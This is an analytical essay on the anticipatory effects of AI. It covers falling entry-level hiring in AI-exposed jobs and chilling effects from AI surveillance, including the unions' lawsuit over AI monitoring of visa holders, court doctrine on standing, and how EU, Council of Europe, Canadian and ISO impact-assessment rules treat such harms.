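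A hiring slowdown for any reason affects young people most, because more of them are looking for their first job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about hiring freezes and about firms that don't replace people who leave, both of which shrink the youngest group without dismissals. The stable employment of experienced workers is therefore a weaker placebo test than it looks, since a hiring freeze would also barely change it.

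Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while fewer contracts have ended. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and found effects very close to zero for workers and workplaces.

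The Danish result is strong evidence that using chatbots had not yet cut hours or earnings much. It is weaker evidence about anticipation. If employers who don't use AI are also hiring fewer people because they expect it to improve, comparing them with employers who do use it will show no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the problems with studies that compare firms in this way.

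*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of adoption. It found that firms that adopted AI coding assistants hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but did not lose more staff or cut back on internal transfers. They shifted towards experienced people with advanced degrees and knowledge of the firm. AI therefore probably explains at least part of the decline among programmers. The paper doesn't show whether firms hired fewer juniors because the assistants were already doing junior work or because adopting the assistants convinced managers that they soon would.

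### Five explanations and the records that would separate them

Hiring could fall because of what AI does, because of what people expect it to do, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Each explanation should produce different evidence.

| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| AI does the work | Hiring falls after a firm starts using AI, and the remaining staff produce as much as before |
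| Employers cut ahead of expected gains | Hiring falls before a firm makes much use of AI, and output per worker doesn't rise to match |
| Young people stay away | Fewer people apply, vacancies stay open longer and starting pay rises |
| Higher interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that rely on borrowing, whatever their exposure to AI, and recovers as rates fall |
| Earlier over-hiring | Hiring falls most at firms that grew fastest in 2020–2022, and stops falling once they reach their usual size |

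Over-hiring by technology companies can't explain much of the ADP result, because the gap is about as large without technology firms or computer occupations. There is also little sign that young people are avoiding exposed jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, so the fear exists. But if it were keeping many young people out of exposed jobs, employers should be paying young recruits more to take them, as they did with the teamsters. In the ADP data, young recruits' starting pay has no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Pay can be slow to adjust, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, so a small effect is still possible.

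Some of the evidence that AI is replacing young workers comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, while working with AI had no clear effect on their employment. Higher interest rates wouldn't produce this pattern, but employers' expectations would, because a manager who plans to replace juniors next year will stop hiring them for the tasks that AI seems most able to take over.

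Many employers say they are acting early. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) report that a survey of executives suggests companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the most common answer from managers was that AI would have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, but 31.3% expected it to reduce that hiring and 5.5% expected it to increase it. Fortune (2026) quotes one of the researchers behind a survey of finance chiefs as saying that companies see AI's potential without the financial results to match.

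Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, however. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 59% of the 1,000 hiring managers in a Resume.org survey said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money troubles do. A company that is cutting jobs because it over-hired in 2021 may cite AI instead. Executives' statements about their motives are therefore poor evidence of anticipation unless they made them before the cuts, preferably in private.

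### Changing what employers expect

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested the effect of employers' expectations with an information experiment. They surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. Each adviser estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a machine could do. Nearly all guessed lower than the estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The researchers then showed the institute's estimates to randomly chosen advisers.

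Advisers who saw all four figures raised their own estimates by between 9 and 13 percentage points. They also expected higher revenue and profits, and became more likely to plan to adopt AI. But the number of people they planned to hire or dismiss over the next three years did not detectably change. The researchers also matched the respondents to Germany's largest collection of job adverts. Between April and August 2025, the estimated effect of the change in beliefs on the chance that a firm advertised a job was an increase of 0.15 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

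The advert data are compatible with moderate effects, although Brüll and colleagues conclude that they rule them out. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to +0.50 percentage points, but only 1.3% of firms would have advertised a job anyway, so the true effect could be anything from a 15% fall in that share to a 38% rise. The unchanged hiring plans are more informative, though stating a plan doesn't commit a firm to it.

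This is still the most direct evidence on whether employers cut jobs because they expect AI to take them over, and it suggests that these firms didn't, at least in the short run. After their beliefs changed, advisers who already used AI regularly did plan somewhat less hiring, but also fewer dismissals. German tax advice is unusual, though. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that could automate some of a clerk's work might take on clients it had been turning away. The law also reserves many filings for licensed advisers. A large American software company with plenty of applicants might respond quite differently.

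The exclusion restriction could fail here too. A chart from a government institute showing that an adviser has badly underestimated automation may change her estimate and also make her feel behind her competitors. If she then hires someone who understands AI, the hire would offset a cut elsewhere and leave the total unchanged.

Researchers would need monthly records of each firm's AI use, job adverts, applications, starting pay and output to separate the five explanations. They would also need to know what managers expected of AI before they changed their hiring. ADP's data can't provide this, because the firms are anonymous. With such records, researchers could look for firms that barely use AI but whose managers expect a lot from it. If these firms cut entry-level hiring more than similar firms with low expectations, and their output per worker didn't rise, anticipation would be the most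 likely cause.

Optimistic managers may differ from pessimistic ones in other ways, so the next step would be to repeat the German experiment among firms that recruit many graduates. If 30% of firms would normally advertise an entry-level job within a year, and the information lowered this to 27%, the experiment would need about 3,550 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

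## When changed behaviour counts as a harm

A study can show that people changed their behaviour because they expected an AI system without showing that anybody is worse off. A warehouse worker who stops stealing because he might be on camera has changed his behaviour, and so has a student who stops going to protests for the same reason. To tell such cases apart, an assessor can ask whether the activity people gave up was lawful and valuable, whether their belief about the system was accurate, whether they could have chosen otherwise without undue hardship, and whether other people lose too.

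### Four tests on one case

The lawsuit by the UAW and two other unions over the monitoring of visa holders is detailed enough to try all four questions on, though the details are the unions' allegations.

The unions say the views the government is looking for include "hostile attitudes" towards American culture and comments that officials think make light of the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Some of this speech is offensive, but citizens can generally say such things lawfully, and the unions argue that the First Amendment also protects noncitizens who are in the country lawfully. Members also gave up less controversial activities, such as taking part in union elections and serving as union leaders. Grading each abandoned post would mean grading opinions, so it is safer for an assessor to presume that lawful speech is valuable.

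The accuracy of the members' belief depends on whether the system exists, would notice them and would lead to consequences. The government has repeatedly said that it uses AI to vet visa holders, although the exact tools are unknown, according to The Intercept (2025). Officials also threatened to punish people for their posts and then detained some of them. A noncitizen critic's fear is therefore well founded. A citizen who fears her own deportation is probably mistaken, but one who keeps quiet to protect her noncitizen husband is not. Outsiders can't calculate the chance that a particular post will lead to trouble, so an assessor can't say whether people overestimate it. Accuracy mainly affects the remedy, because the system itself has to change unless the belief is false and can be corrected with information.

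A visa holder who stopped posting her opinions could have carried on and risked detention, or left the country. It isn't reasonable to expect someone to do either in order to express an opinion. She could easily have moved to a private chat, but her posts wouldn't have reached the public there. Workers often have poor alternatives too. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, found that monitored workers fell back on individual tactics, including quitting, and treats this as a sign of how little power they have. How much a worker loses by quitting depends on what other jobs are available.

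Other people lost as well. The unions say that some prospective members decided not to join, and that the unions had to divert resources to make up for lost participation. Losses to others are less certain when job applicants adjust their answers for an AI, because the effect on rivals and employers depends on whether the applicants improved or only gamed the test.

The visa case meets all four tests if the allegations are true, but many cases will meet only some. An assessor shouldn't add the answers up into a score. If a monitor stops only theft, the lost activity isn't a harm, however accurate the thieves' beliefs were. People who give up something valuable because of a silly rumour have still lost it.

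### When being watched or warned helps

The threat in the Danish tax letters was useful because other taxpayers benefit when people declare more of their income. In a field experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer, *Money or Monitoring* randomly varied how closely new workers were monitored. Closer monitoring improved their performance, as judged by managers, but also made them more likely to quit. The employer gained something, but the quits suggest that some workers were worse off.

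Accurate warnings can also help people choose. *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages* (de Koning, Dur and Fouarge, 2026) reports an experiment with 28,186 pupils aged 13 to 16 at 243 Dutch schools. The pupils were on a track that usually leads to vocational training. In a career guidance program their schools already used, each pupil took a test, received a shortlist of 20 occupations, picked five favourites and guessed the job opportunities and hourly pay in those five. At randomly chosen schools, the program then showed pupils forecasts of the job opportunities, and at some of these schools it also showed typical pay.

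Pupils had been too optimistic, especially about the occupations they liked most, and the information made their beliefs more accurate. Official records covering up to seven years show that informed pupils entered programmes leading to occupations with up to 2.4% better job opportunities and 1.4% higher hourly pay. Among the pupils who had graduated by the end of the study, about half of the total, job opportunities were up to 3.1% better for the informed group, but the 1% difference in pay could easily be chance. These figures describe the occupations the programmes lead to, not the pupils' own earnings.

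The gains are small, but informing each pupil cost only €2.13. On a wage of €15 an hour, 1.4% is 21 cents, or about €340 over a year of 1,600 hours.

The long-term results leave out the pupils who most needed a warning, the 37.7% who had no favourite with good job opportunities among their five. A programming error showed forecasts to such pupils in the comparison group as well, so the researchers dropped them from both groups. That keeps the comparison fair, but the results don't show whether the information would have helped these pupils more or simply discouraged them.

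The experiment also didn't test forecasts about AI, which are much less certain. A confident but wrong forecast could have steered the same pupils away from good jobs. Even a correct one could help less if every school used it, because more pupils would compete for the same jobs. The forecast itself might also cause a shortage of workers in the occupations they avoided.

### The rules that ought to change

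In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Penney worry about a loss that wouldn't show up for decades. They imagine AI systems that work like speed cameras for every rule, detecting each offence and fining the offender immediately. Such systems would also enforce rules that society might later regret. In their account, same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were first illegal and considered immoral, then considered moral but still illegal, and finally legal. This required a counterculture that could experiment and show others that morality could change. If surveillance prevents those experiments, they argue, "social progress becomes impossible".

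"Impossible" is too strong. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in 1961 as part of a general revision of its criminal code, well before the gay liberation movement became prominent. Strict enforcement can also turn the public against a law, as Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address. But if fear stops everyone from breaking the law, there will be no sympathetic defendants for the public to rally around. Schneier and Penney are probably right that very effective enforcement would slow some kinds of social change, but they offer historical examples and don't measure how much.

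An assessor can't wait 30 years to find out, but could check whether employees' posts cover a narrower range of opinions after a monitor is announced.

Both arguments show limits in the four tests. An accurate belief can do either good or harm. The Dutch pupils benefited because their beliefs became more accurate, whereas people in Schneier and Penney's scenario hold back because they correctly believe they will be caught. The tests also need to handle unjust laws. A gay man who avoided relationships in 1955 for fear of the police gave up something valuable but unlawful. An assessor who counts only lawful activities would side with the existing law in every such case, so the test should make an exception for activities banned by laws that violate people's rights.

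### Putting a value on the loss

One way to value freedom from monitoring is to measure how much pay people would give up for it. Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, asked 2,614 people, recruited through an employment centre in Massachusetts, to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs. Pay and five other features varied at random. Some jobs tracked only work quality and weekly productivity, while others added audio, video, location and software surveillance that covered conversations with colleagues. If someone picks a job at $24 an hour without the added surveillance over an otherwise identical job at $26 with it, avoiding it is worth at least $2 an hour to them.

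Across 22,222 choices, people treated the extra surveillance as equivalent to a 16% pay cut, or about $4 an hour for someone earning $26. The choices were hypothetical, and only about 3% of those invited took part. The estimate also combines direct and anticipatory effects, since people may dislike surveillance partly because they expect it to get them disciplined.

The amount depends on how researchers ask. *Willingness to Pay for Job Characteristics in Later Life* (2026) found that Dutch workers aged 45 to 75 wanted substantial compensation for more demanding conditions but would give up little pay for easier ones. An assessor must therefore decide whether employees start with a right not to be monitored, which the employer must pay them to give up, or must pay to avoid monitoring. The second approach will usually give a lower figure, and poorer workers can afford to offer less.

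Lost output and earnings are easier to add up, but they can make a harmful system look good. At the car manufacturer, better performance would count as a gain, while a worker who hated the monitoring but couldn't afford to leave wouldn't be counted at all. Lost output can also be hard to see. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which US workers withheld expertise when they learned that surveillance data could train AI to replicate it. An employer might not notice that loss until somebody needed the knowledge.

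Measures of wellbeing can disagree with measures based on pay. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge an imaginary assembly-line job before and after the factory introduced a new safety system. People who read that an AI would watch for hazards expected the worker to be slightly less satisfied than those who read about human supervisors did, by 0.15 standard deviations. Having humans work alongside the AI hardly reduced this difference. Yet the AI barely changed what people considered fair pay. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about €15 a month, or roughly half a percent of the average answer.

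Lewis's 16% and Nikolova's half a percent differ so much partly because the studies asked different questions. Lewis's participants imagined their own job with much more surveillance, while Nikolova's judged someone else's job, monitored by either a human or an AI. The purpose of the monitoring also differed, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that monitoring used to discipline workers was much more strongly linked to poor health and wellbeing than monitoring used to support them. Nikolova's participants may also have thought that money was the wrong remedy for a loss of dignity. An assessor who looked only at fair pay would have found almost no harm.

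A rights-based approach does not subtract the losses from the gains. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over ordinary policy goals. Suppose a monitor saves a company $500,000 a year. Of its 1,000 employees, 950 would each pay $200 a year to avoid the monitor. The other 50 stop organising a union because of it, and would each pay $4,000 a year to avoid it. The employees' losses total $390,000, so the net gain in a cost-benefit analysis is $110,000. On a rights-based view, the company may not sacrifice 50 people's freedom to organise for those savings, even if the savings were ten times as large.

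The unions' lawsuit takes this approach, since it asks the court to end the surveillance programme rather than put a monetary value on people's silence. But rights don't help an assessor choose between two lawful monitoring systems that both make people slightly miserable. The estimates of pay and distress are more useful for that decision.

### Who answers for a false belief

If no AI was reading messages at the Environmental Protection Agency, any staff who held back did so because of a rumour. The agency may still be responsible for their silence, because Trump appointees reportedly started the rumour and the agency's response didn't clearly deny it. An employer that hears of a false rumour and could easily correct it is answerable for the resulting silence if it chooses to stay vague, particularly if the silence suits it. Staff may not believe a denial without an outside inspection.

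People who exaggerate a system's abilities share responsibility for how others react to it. Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, as saying that citizens will be "on their best behavior" because of constant recording and reporting. If a company makes a promise like this to sell cameras that can't fulfil it, the company has helped to create the fear, even if a police force runs the cameras. Campaigners and journalists can exaggerate too, but when they accurately describe a real system, the organisation running it is responsible for the reaction.

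An information experiment could estimate how much of the loss comes from exaggeration. Suppose employees write 10 forum posts a month if they read nothing about a monitor, 9 after reading an accurate description and 7 after reading the vendor's advert. The monitor itself accounts for one of the three lost posts, and the exaggeration for the other two. An employer that repeated the advert without checking it shares responsibility for those two.

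A belief can also become false after someone has acted on it. In June 2025, the Trump administration gave the Department of Homeland Security data on noncitizens enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A federal court temporarily blocked such sharing for immigration enforcement in 20 states, but KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, thinks the administration's decision probably still adds to patients' fears. A patient in one of those states who avoids the doctor may now overestimate the risk, but the government gave her good reason to fear it.

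A loss can belong in the assessment even when nobody is to blame for it. For example, employees may misread a news story about another company and still hold back after their own employer has promptly denied the rumour and let an outsider check.

### Losses that averages hide

In a survey of immigrants that KFF ran with the New York Times in autumn 2025, 14% said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. Among those who were probably undocumented, the figure was 48%. The survey wasn't about AI, but the same problem of uneven fear arises whenever a system threatens some people much more than others.

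Counting missed appointments would have hidden even more. In the same survey, 29% of immigrants had skipped or postponed care in the past year, but only about a fifth of that group gave immigration concerns as a reason. Far more cited cost or a lack of insurance, so a clinic's total would mostly measure whether people could afford to come.

Effects on small groups are also easy to miss statistically. If noncitizens do 5% of the sensitive reading in an online library and cut it by half, total reading falls by only 2.5%. Penney's estimate for Wikipedia had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a study that imprecise could not detect the fall. A random survey of 1,000 people would include about 50 members of such a group, and their answers would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The assessor would need to deliberately recruit many more of them.

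An assessor also cannot assume which groups mind surveillance most. In Lewis's experiment, women disliked it more than men did, and non-white respondents disliked it less than white respondents did. Individuals also varied widely around the 16% average. If preferences follow a bell curve, as one of his models assumes, about one person in six would prefer the more heavily monitored job at the same pay, and another one in six would give up nearly a third of their wages or more to avoid it.

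Trying to identify the people who lose most can frighten them. The three unions in the visa lawsuit don't collect information on their members' citizenship, and an employer that began asking for it to study fear of monitoring would create another record for employees to worry about. An outside organisation that employees trust could run an anonymous survey instead, and give the employer results only for groups large enough that nobody could be identified.

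## What courts and impact assessments ask for

The UAW and the two other unions had to show that they were entitled to sue, which US federal courts call standing, before a judge would consider whether the monitoring of visa holders is lawful. A plaintiff must have suffered a real or imminent injury, the defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. An organisation can sue over its own losses, or on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone.

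These rules require evidence similar to that needed to show an anticipatory harm, including a loss and a cause. But the courts have focused on whether the plaintiffs' fear was justified, and much less on how far people changed their behaviour.

### Fear of a general programme

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the US Army for collecting information about civilian protest, arguing that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough without "specific present objective harm" or a specific threat of it. The activists' lawyer had also conceded that his clients were not "cowed and chilled", though people who are too frightened to speak are also unlikely to sue.

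In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Some had stopped discussing sensitive matters by phone or email and flown abroad to meet their contacts instead. The US Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by five to four. It held that interception had to be "certainly impending" and that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid something that might never happen.

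The Court listed five things that would all have to happen before the government intercepted a plaintiff's messages, beginning with a decision to target one of the plaintiff's foreign contacts. If each step were 80% likely once the previous ones had happened, the chance of interception would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A careful lawyer might well pay for a flight to avoid that risk of exposing a client, but a harm with a 33% chance of happening is far from "certainly impending". Better measurement of the plaintiffs' behaviour would not have helped them, because the Court objected that the surveillance itself was not likely enough.

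The ruling came about three months before the first Snowden stories. Those stories revealed an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York let the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sue over the call-records programme, but Wikimedia's case against the NSA never went to trial.

### A demand sent to one organisation

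The Supreme Court unanimously accepted a deterrent effect as an injury in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on 29 April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious non-profit, for personal information about its donors. The subpoena included two warnings of penalties for refusing. Lower courts had held that First Choice had no injury until a court ordered it to comply.

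According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Court ruled that demands for donors' names discourage people from associating with a group from the moment an official makes them. First Choice relied on the subpoena, its practice of keeping donors' details private, and donors' statements about why anonymity mattered. The attorney general later promised not to publish the names, but the Court held that this did not cure the injury.

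The summary includes no count of lost donations. The subpoena was the main evidence of harm because it named First Choice, listed what the state wanted and threatened a penalty. First Choice therefore did not have to prove that it was on a secret list. In *Laird*, by contrast, anyone who knew about the Army's programme could have claimed to fear it, and judges worry about letting the whole public sue.

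The distinction is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If a demand for 5,000 donors' names drives away 10% of them, 500 people withdraw. If a general programme makes 1% of a million people hold back, it affects 10,000 people, but each of them will find it harder to sue.

### The unions' case against the State Department

The visa programme has features of both kinds. The unions allege that it covers every visa holder and permanent resident in the country, which makes it general, but officials have also publicly threatened critics and detained some of them.

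The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) challenged the use of the union survey as evidence of standing. The government argued that the results didn't show what each respondent understood about the programme, what they had intended to say, or why they changed their behaviour. It added that plaintiffs must link a particular person's injury to a particular agency's action, because the State Department, which issues visas, and the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, did different things at different times.

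This is a fair criticism of the totals. The survey counted deleted accounts and withheld posts, but its percentages can't link a particular member's silence to a particular agency. The government also objected that 254 of the 471 UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens. It argued that they had misunderstood a programme aimed at noncitizens, and that no citizen could reasonably fear immigration consequences, even for an associate. This objection is weaker because many of these citizens were trying to protect someone else, as the Hispanic citizens who avoided food stamps seem to have been. Their fear may not give them a right to sue, but an assessor should still count their silence.

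The unions also described 23 anonymous members individually. One permanent resident or visa holder, "AFT Doe 8", had avoided applying for immigration benefits because applicants must disclose their social media accounts. The *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026) objected that the complaint didn't say this person had intended to apply before the programme began. A researcher would also ask whether the person would have applied without the programme. The government raised a similar objection about members who had lost sources of information: the complaint said that some accounts they relied on had gone quiet, but not that those accounts belonged to other union members.

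EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the unions don't need to predict a future punishment, because the government is already watching and threatening their members. It lists four present injuries: surveillance that singles out certain opinions, threats meant to silence people, forced disclosure of social media accounts, and the loss of speech that members had a right to hear. The surveillance is a direct effect, since it injures even a person who keeps posting and never feels afraid. The loss of speech depends on other people holding back. The unions also claimed injuries of their own, because frightened members are harder to organise and the unions had to spend money responding.

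The government replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", the same reasoning that *Clapper* applied to the plaintiffs' flights. It also denied that the complaint plausibly showed surveillance of everyone. The immigration benefits agency reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, far fewer than the millions of people the unions say the programme covers. That figure doesn't rule out wider automated scanning, and no count of official checks can measure how many people fear being checked.

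Smith (2026), in *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit*, reported that the unions told the judge *First Choice* supported their standing to sue. The government read the decision the opposite way, stressing that the state had singled out First Choice for investigation, whereas the plaintiffs in *Laird* objected to the "mere existence" of a programme.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He concluded that the unions can sue both for themselves and for their members, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, calls the ruling their first major win in the case in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. By mid-November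 the court had granted no remedy and had not ruled on whether the programme is lawful.

At this stage a judge generally assumes that a plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't validate the survey. If the case goes further, the unions will need evidence for those claims. One member's well-documented injury could matter more than the 61%, because the law requires only one injured member. An impact assessor needs a reliable percentage more than a single case.

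It can also be hard to show that a court ruling would remedy the harm. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) describes a failed challenge by two documentary film organisations to the rule that visa applicants disclose their social media history. The appeals court held that, even if the rule had injured the organisations, they had not shown that winning would remedy the injury. Chilling effects often raise this problem. In the forum example, switching off the monitor while people still believed it was running restored only one of the three lost posts.

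### When a court accepted a measured effect

The Supreme Court once relied on statistics about people avoiding the government. In 2018, the Trump administration announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. New York and other states sued, arguing that households with noncitizens would not respond and that the states would lose money and seats in Congress because of the undercount.

Census Bureau researchers had compared response rates for the short 2010 census, which didn't ask about citizenship, and a longer survey, which did. All kinds of households were less likely to return the longer form, but the drop was about 5 percentage points larger for those that probably included noncitizens. This difference-in-differences estimate could be too high if noncitizens also disliked the longer form's other questions more than citizens did.

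In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government argued that the fear was unfounded because the law forbids officials to use census answers against anyone. The Court unanimously held that the states had standing anyway, because households were likely to react in a predictable way. It blocked the citizenship question on another ground. So people's belief that officials will break the law can support a lawsuit, at least when the plaintiff is someone else who is harmed by their reaction. EFF cites the case to argue that the visa programme caused the unions' injuries.

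The Bureau then ran a randomised test, the clearest published example of an official assessment measuring this kind of avoidance. In June 2019 it sent forms to about 480,000 households, half with the citizenship question and half without. Overall response rates didn't differ significantly, but the question slightly lowered response rates in some areas, including those with more noncitizens and those with large Hispanic populations.

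The test may have understated the effect of the question. The dispute had been in the news for over a year, so some people who received the form without the question may already have been too worried to return it.

No well-known assessment of an AI system has used a comparable design. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advised the mayor, came closer than most in 2019, when it published a survey of about 1,100 Londoners on live facial recognition. Nearly four in ten of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used it. The survey gave a useful warning about who might stay away, but it measured people's predictions of their own behaviour. Comparing attendance at similar events with and without the cameras would have tested those predictions.

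### European courts

European judges have been more willing to accept that a general programme affects everyone it could reach. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law allowing secret surveillance creates a "menace of surveillance" for everyone it could apply to. The court refined this in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), holding that people within such a law's reach can complain without showing that anybody watched them if their country offers no effective way to challenge secret surveillance. If the country does offer one, they must show that their own situation puts them at risk of surveillance.

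In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law on storing phone and internet records. It held that storing and using the records without telling people was likely to give them "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance". The court based this on the opinion of its Advocate General, an official who advises the judges. It did not cite a survey or an experiment for this point.

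In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police appear to have used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour and warned that using the technology this way could deter others from protesting. His arrest was a direct effect, but the court inferred the deterrent effect on others without measuring it.

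These courts treat a feeling of surveillance as a reason to require safeguards. They have not shown how common the feeling is, so an assessor shouldn't cite their judgments as evidence of that.

### What the assessment rules cover

Impact assessments could fill this gap, because they don't require an injured plaintiff. Six widely used sets of rules and guidance differ in whether they cover people the system never acts on. The EU has three: the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment, the data protection assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Digital Services Act's assessment of risks from very large platforms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a method called HUDERIA. Canada has its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in 2025.

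| Instrument | What the assessor must or should consider | People the system never acts on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Harm to groups "likely to be affected by its use" | Included if the assessor reads "affected" broadly |
| GDPR, Article 35 | "risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects" | Easily missed if they avoid the system and leave no data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights" | Included, since people may stop exercising a right |
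| HUDERIA | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Included if the assessor consults them |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Effects of an automated decision | Mostly left out |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Effects on "individuals and societies" | Included, but as voluntary guidance |

The AI Act comes closest to describing the harm caused by expecting to be monitored. Recital 32, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that live facial recognition by police in public places may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and "indirectly dissuade" people from assembling. Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create duties. But the Act does require police to complete a fundamental rights assessment before using such a system and to consider the consequences for everyone concerned, which should include people who stay at home because they expect to be watched.

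Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that monitors staff with AI, even though the Act classes many such systems as high-risk. Article 27 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

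The employer will often need a GDPR assessment instead. The regulation defines a data subject as an identifiable person the data are about. If an employee stops using the staff forum, the monitor collects less about her, and an assessor who works from the system's data flows will see a smaller risk. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". A union could speak for employees who have stopped posting, but an organisation can decide that asking isn't appropriate.

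Canada's assessment is a scored questionnaire for government departments that automate decisions about people. It covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, including how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. It works well for a refused benefit, but badly when someone never applies because she expects an algorithm to refuse her, since there is no decision to score.

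The Digital Services Act offers the best opportunity for measurement. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These companies already hold years of daily records of who posts and what they post about. If a platform announced that an AI would scan private messages, it could compare users' behaviour before and after the announcement, or tell some regions first and compare them with the rest.

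Under HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe adopted in late 2024, assessors are meant to judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and to involve the people who may be affected. These criteria make sense for a chilling effect, but an assessor who consults only a system's current users will miss the people who have stopped using it.

None of the six requires a baseline from before people first heard about the system, so a department could follow the rules and still start measuring after some of the harm had occurred.

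### "No reliable way to do so"

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined Section 702 in 2023. It found that the government had not assessed the programme's chilling effects because it had "no reliable way to do so".

The excuse is partly right, because nobody could produce a trustworthy figure for all the speech that Section 702 has prevented. The law dates from 2008, so a researcher can't now recover a clean baseline. The dispute over Wikipedia views also showed how hard it is to trace a fall in reading to one programme, and people may not answer a government survey honestly about their fear of the government.

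But the government could have answered smaller questions. It could have paid a university to give randomly chosen people an accurate description of the programme and then ask them sensitive questions they could skip. Karpa ran a similar study in Kazakhstan, where a reminder of surveillance reduced responses by about three percentage points. If 20% of Americans would skip the questions anyway, a study with about 2,940 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23%. That is small for a government survey. The Census Bureau had tested a question that frightened people on a sample about 80 times as large.

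Such an experiment, like Karpa's, would measure only what one message added to people's existing beliefs. But it would give the government a range for one effect in one setting, which the government did not have in 2023.

Requiring "reliable" evidence of harm can also set a standard that agencies don't apply to the benefits of surveillance. Agencies can't directly observe those benefits either, because they can't see which attacks would have happened without Section 702. An agency that accepts case studies and informed judgement as evidence of benefits should accept evidence of similar quality about harms, as long as its limits are stated.

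### Proof for a lawsuit and proof for a precaution

A plaintiff who wants a court to stop a programme must eventually show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. That standard is reasonable when a judge is about to overrule an elected government. An assessor choosing a safeguard can act on much weaker evidence, depending on how burdensome the safeguard is.

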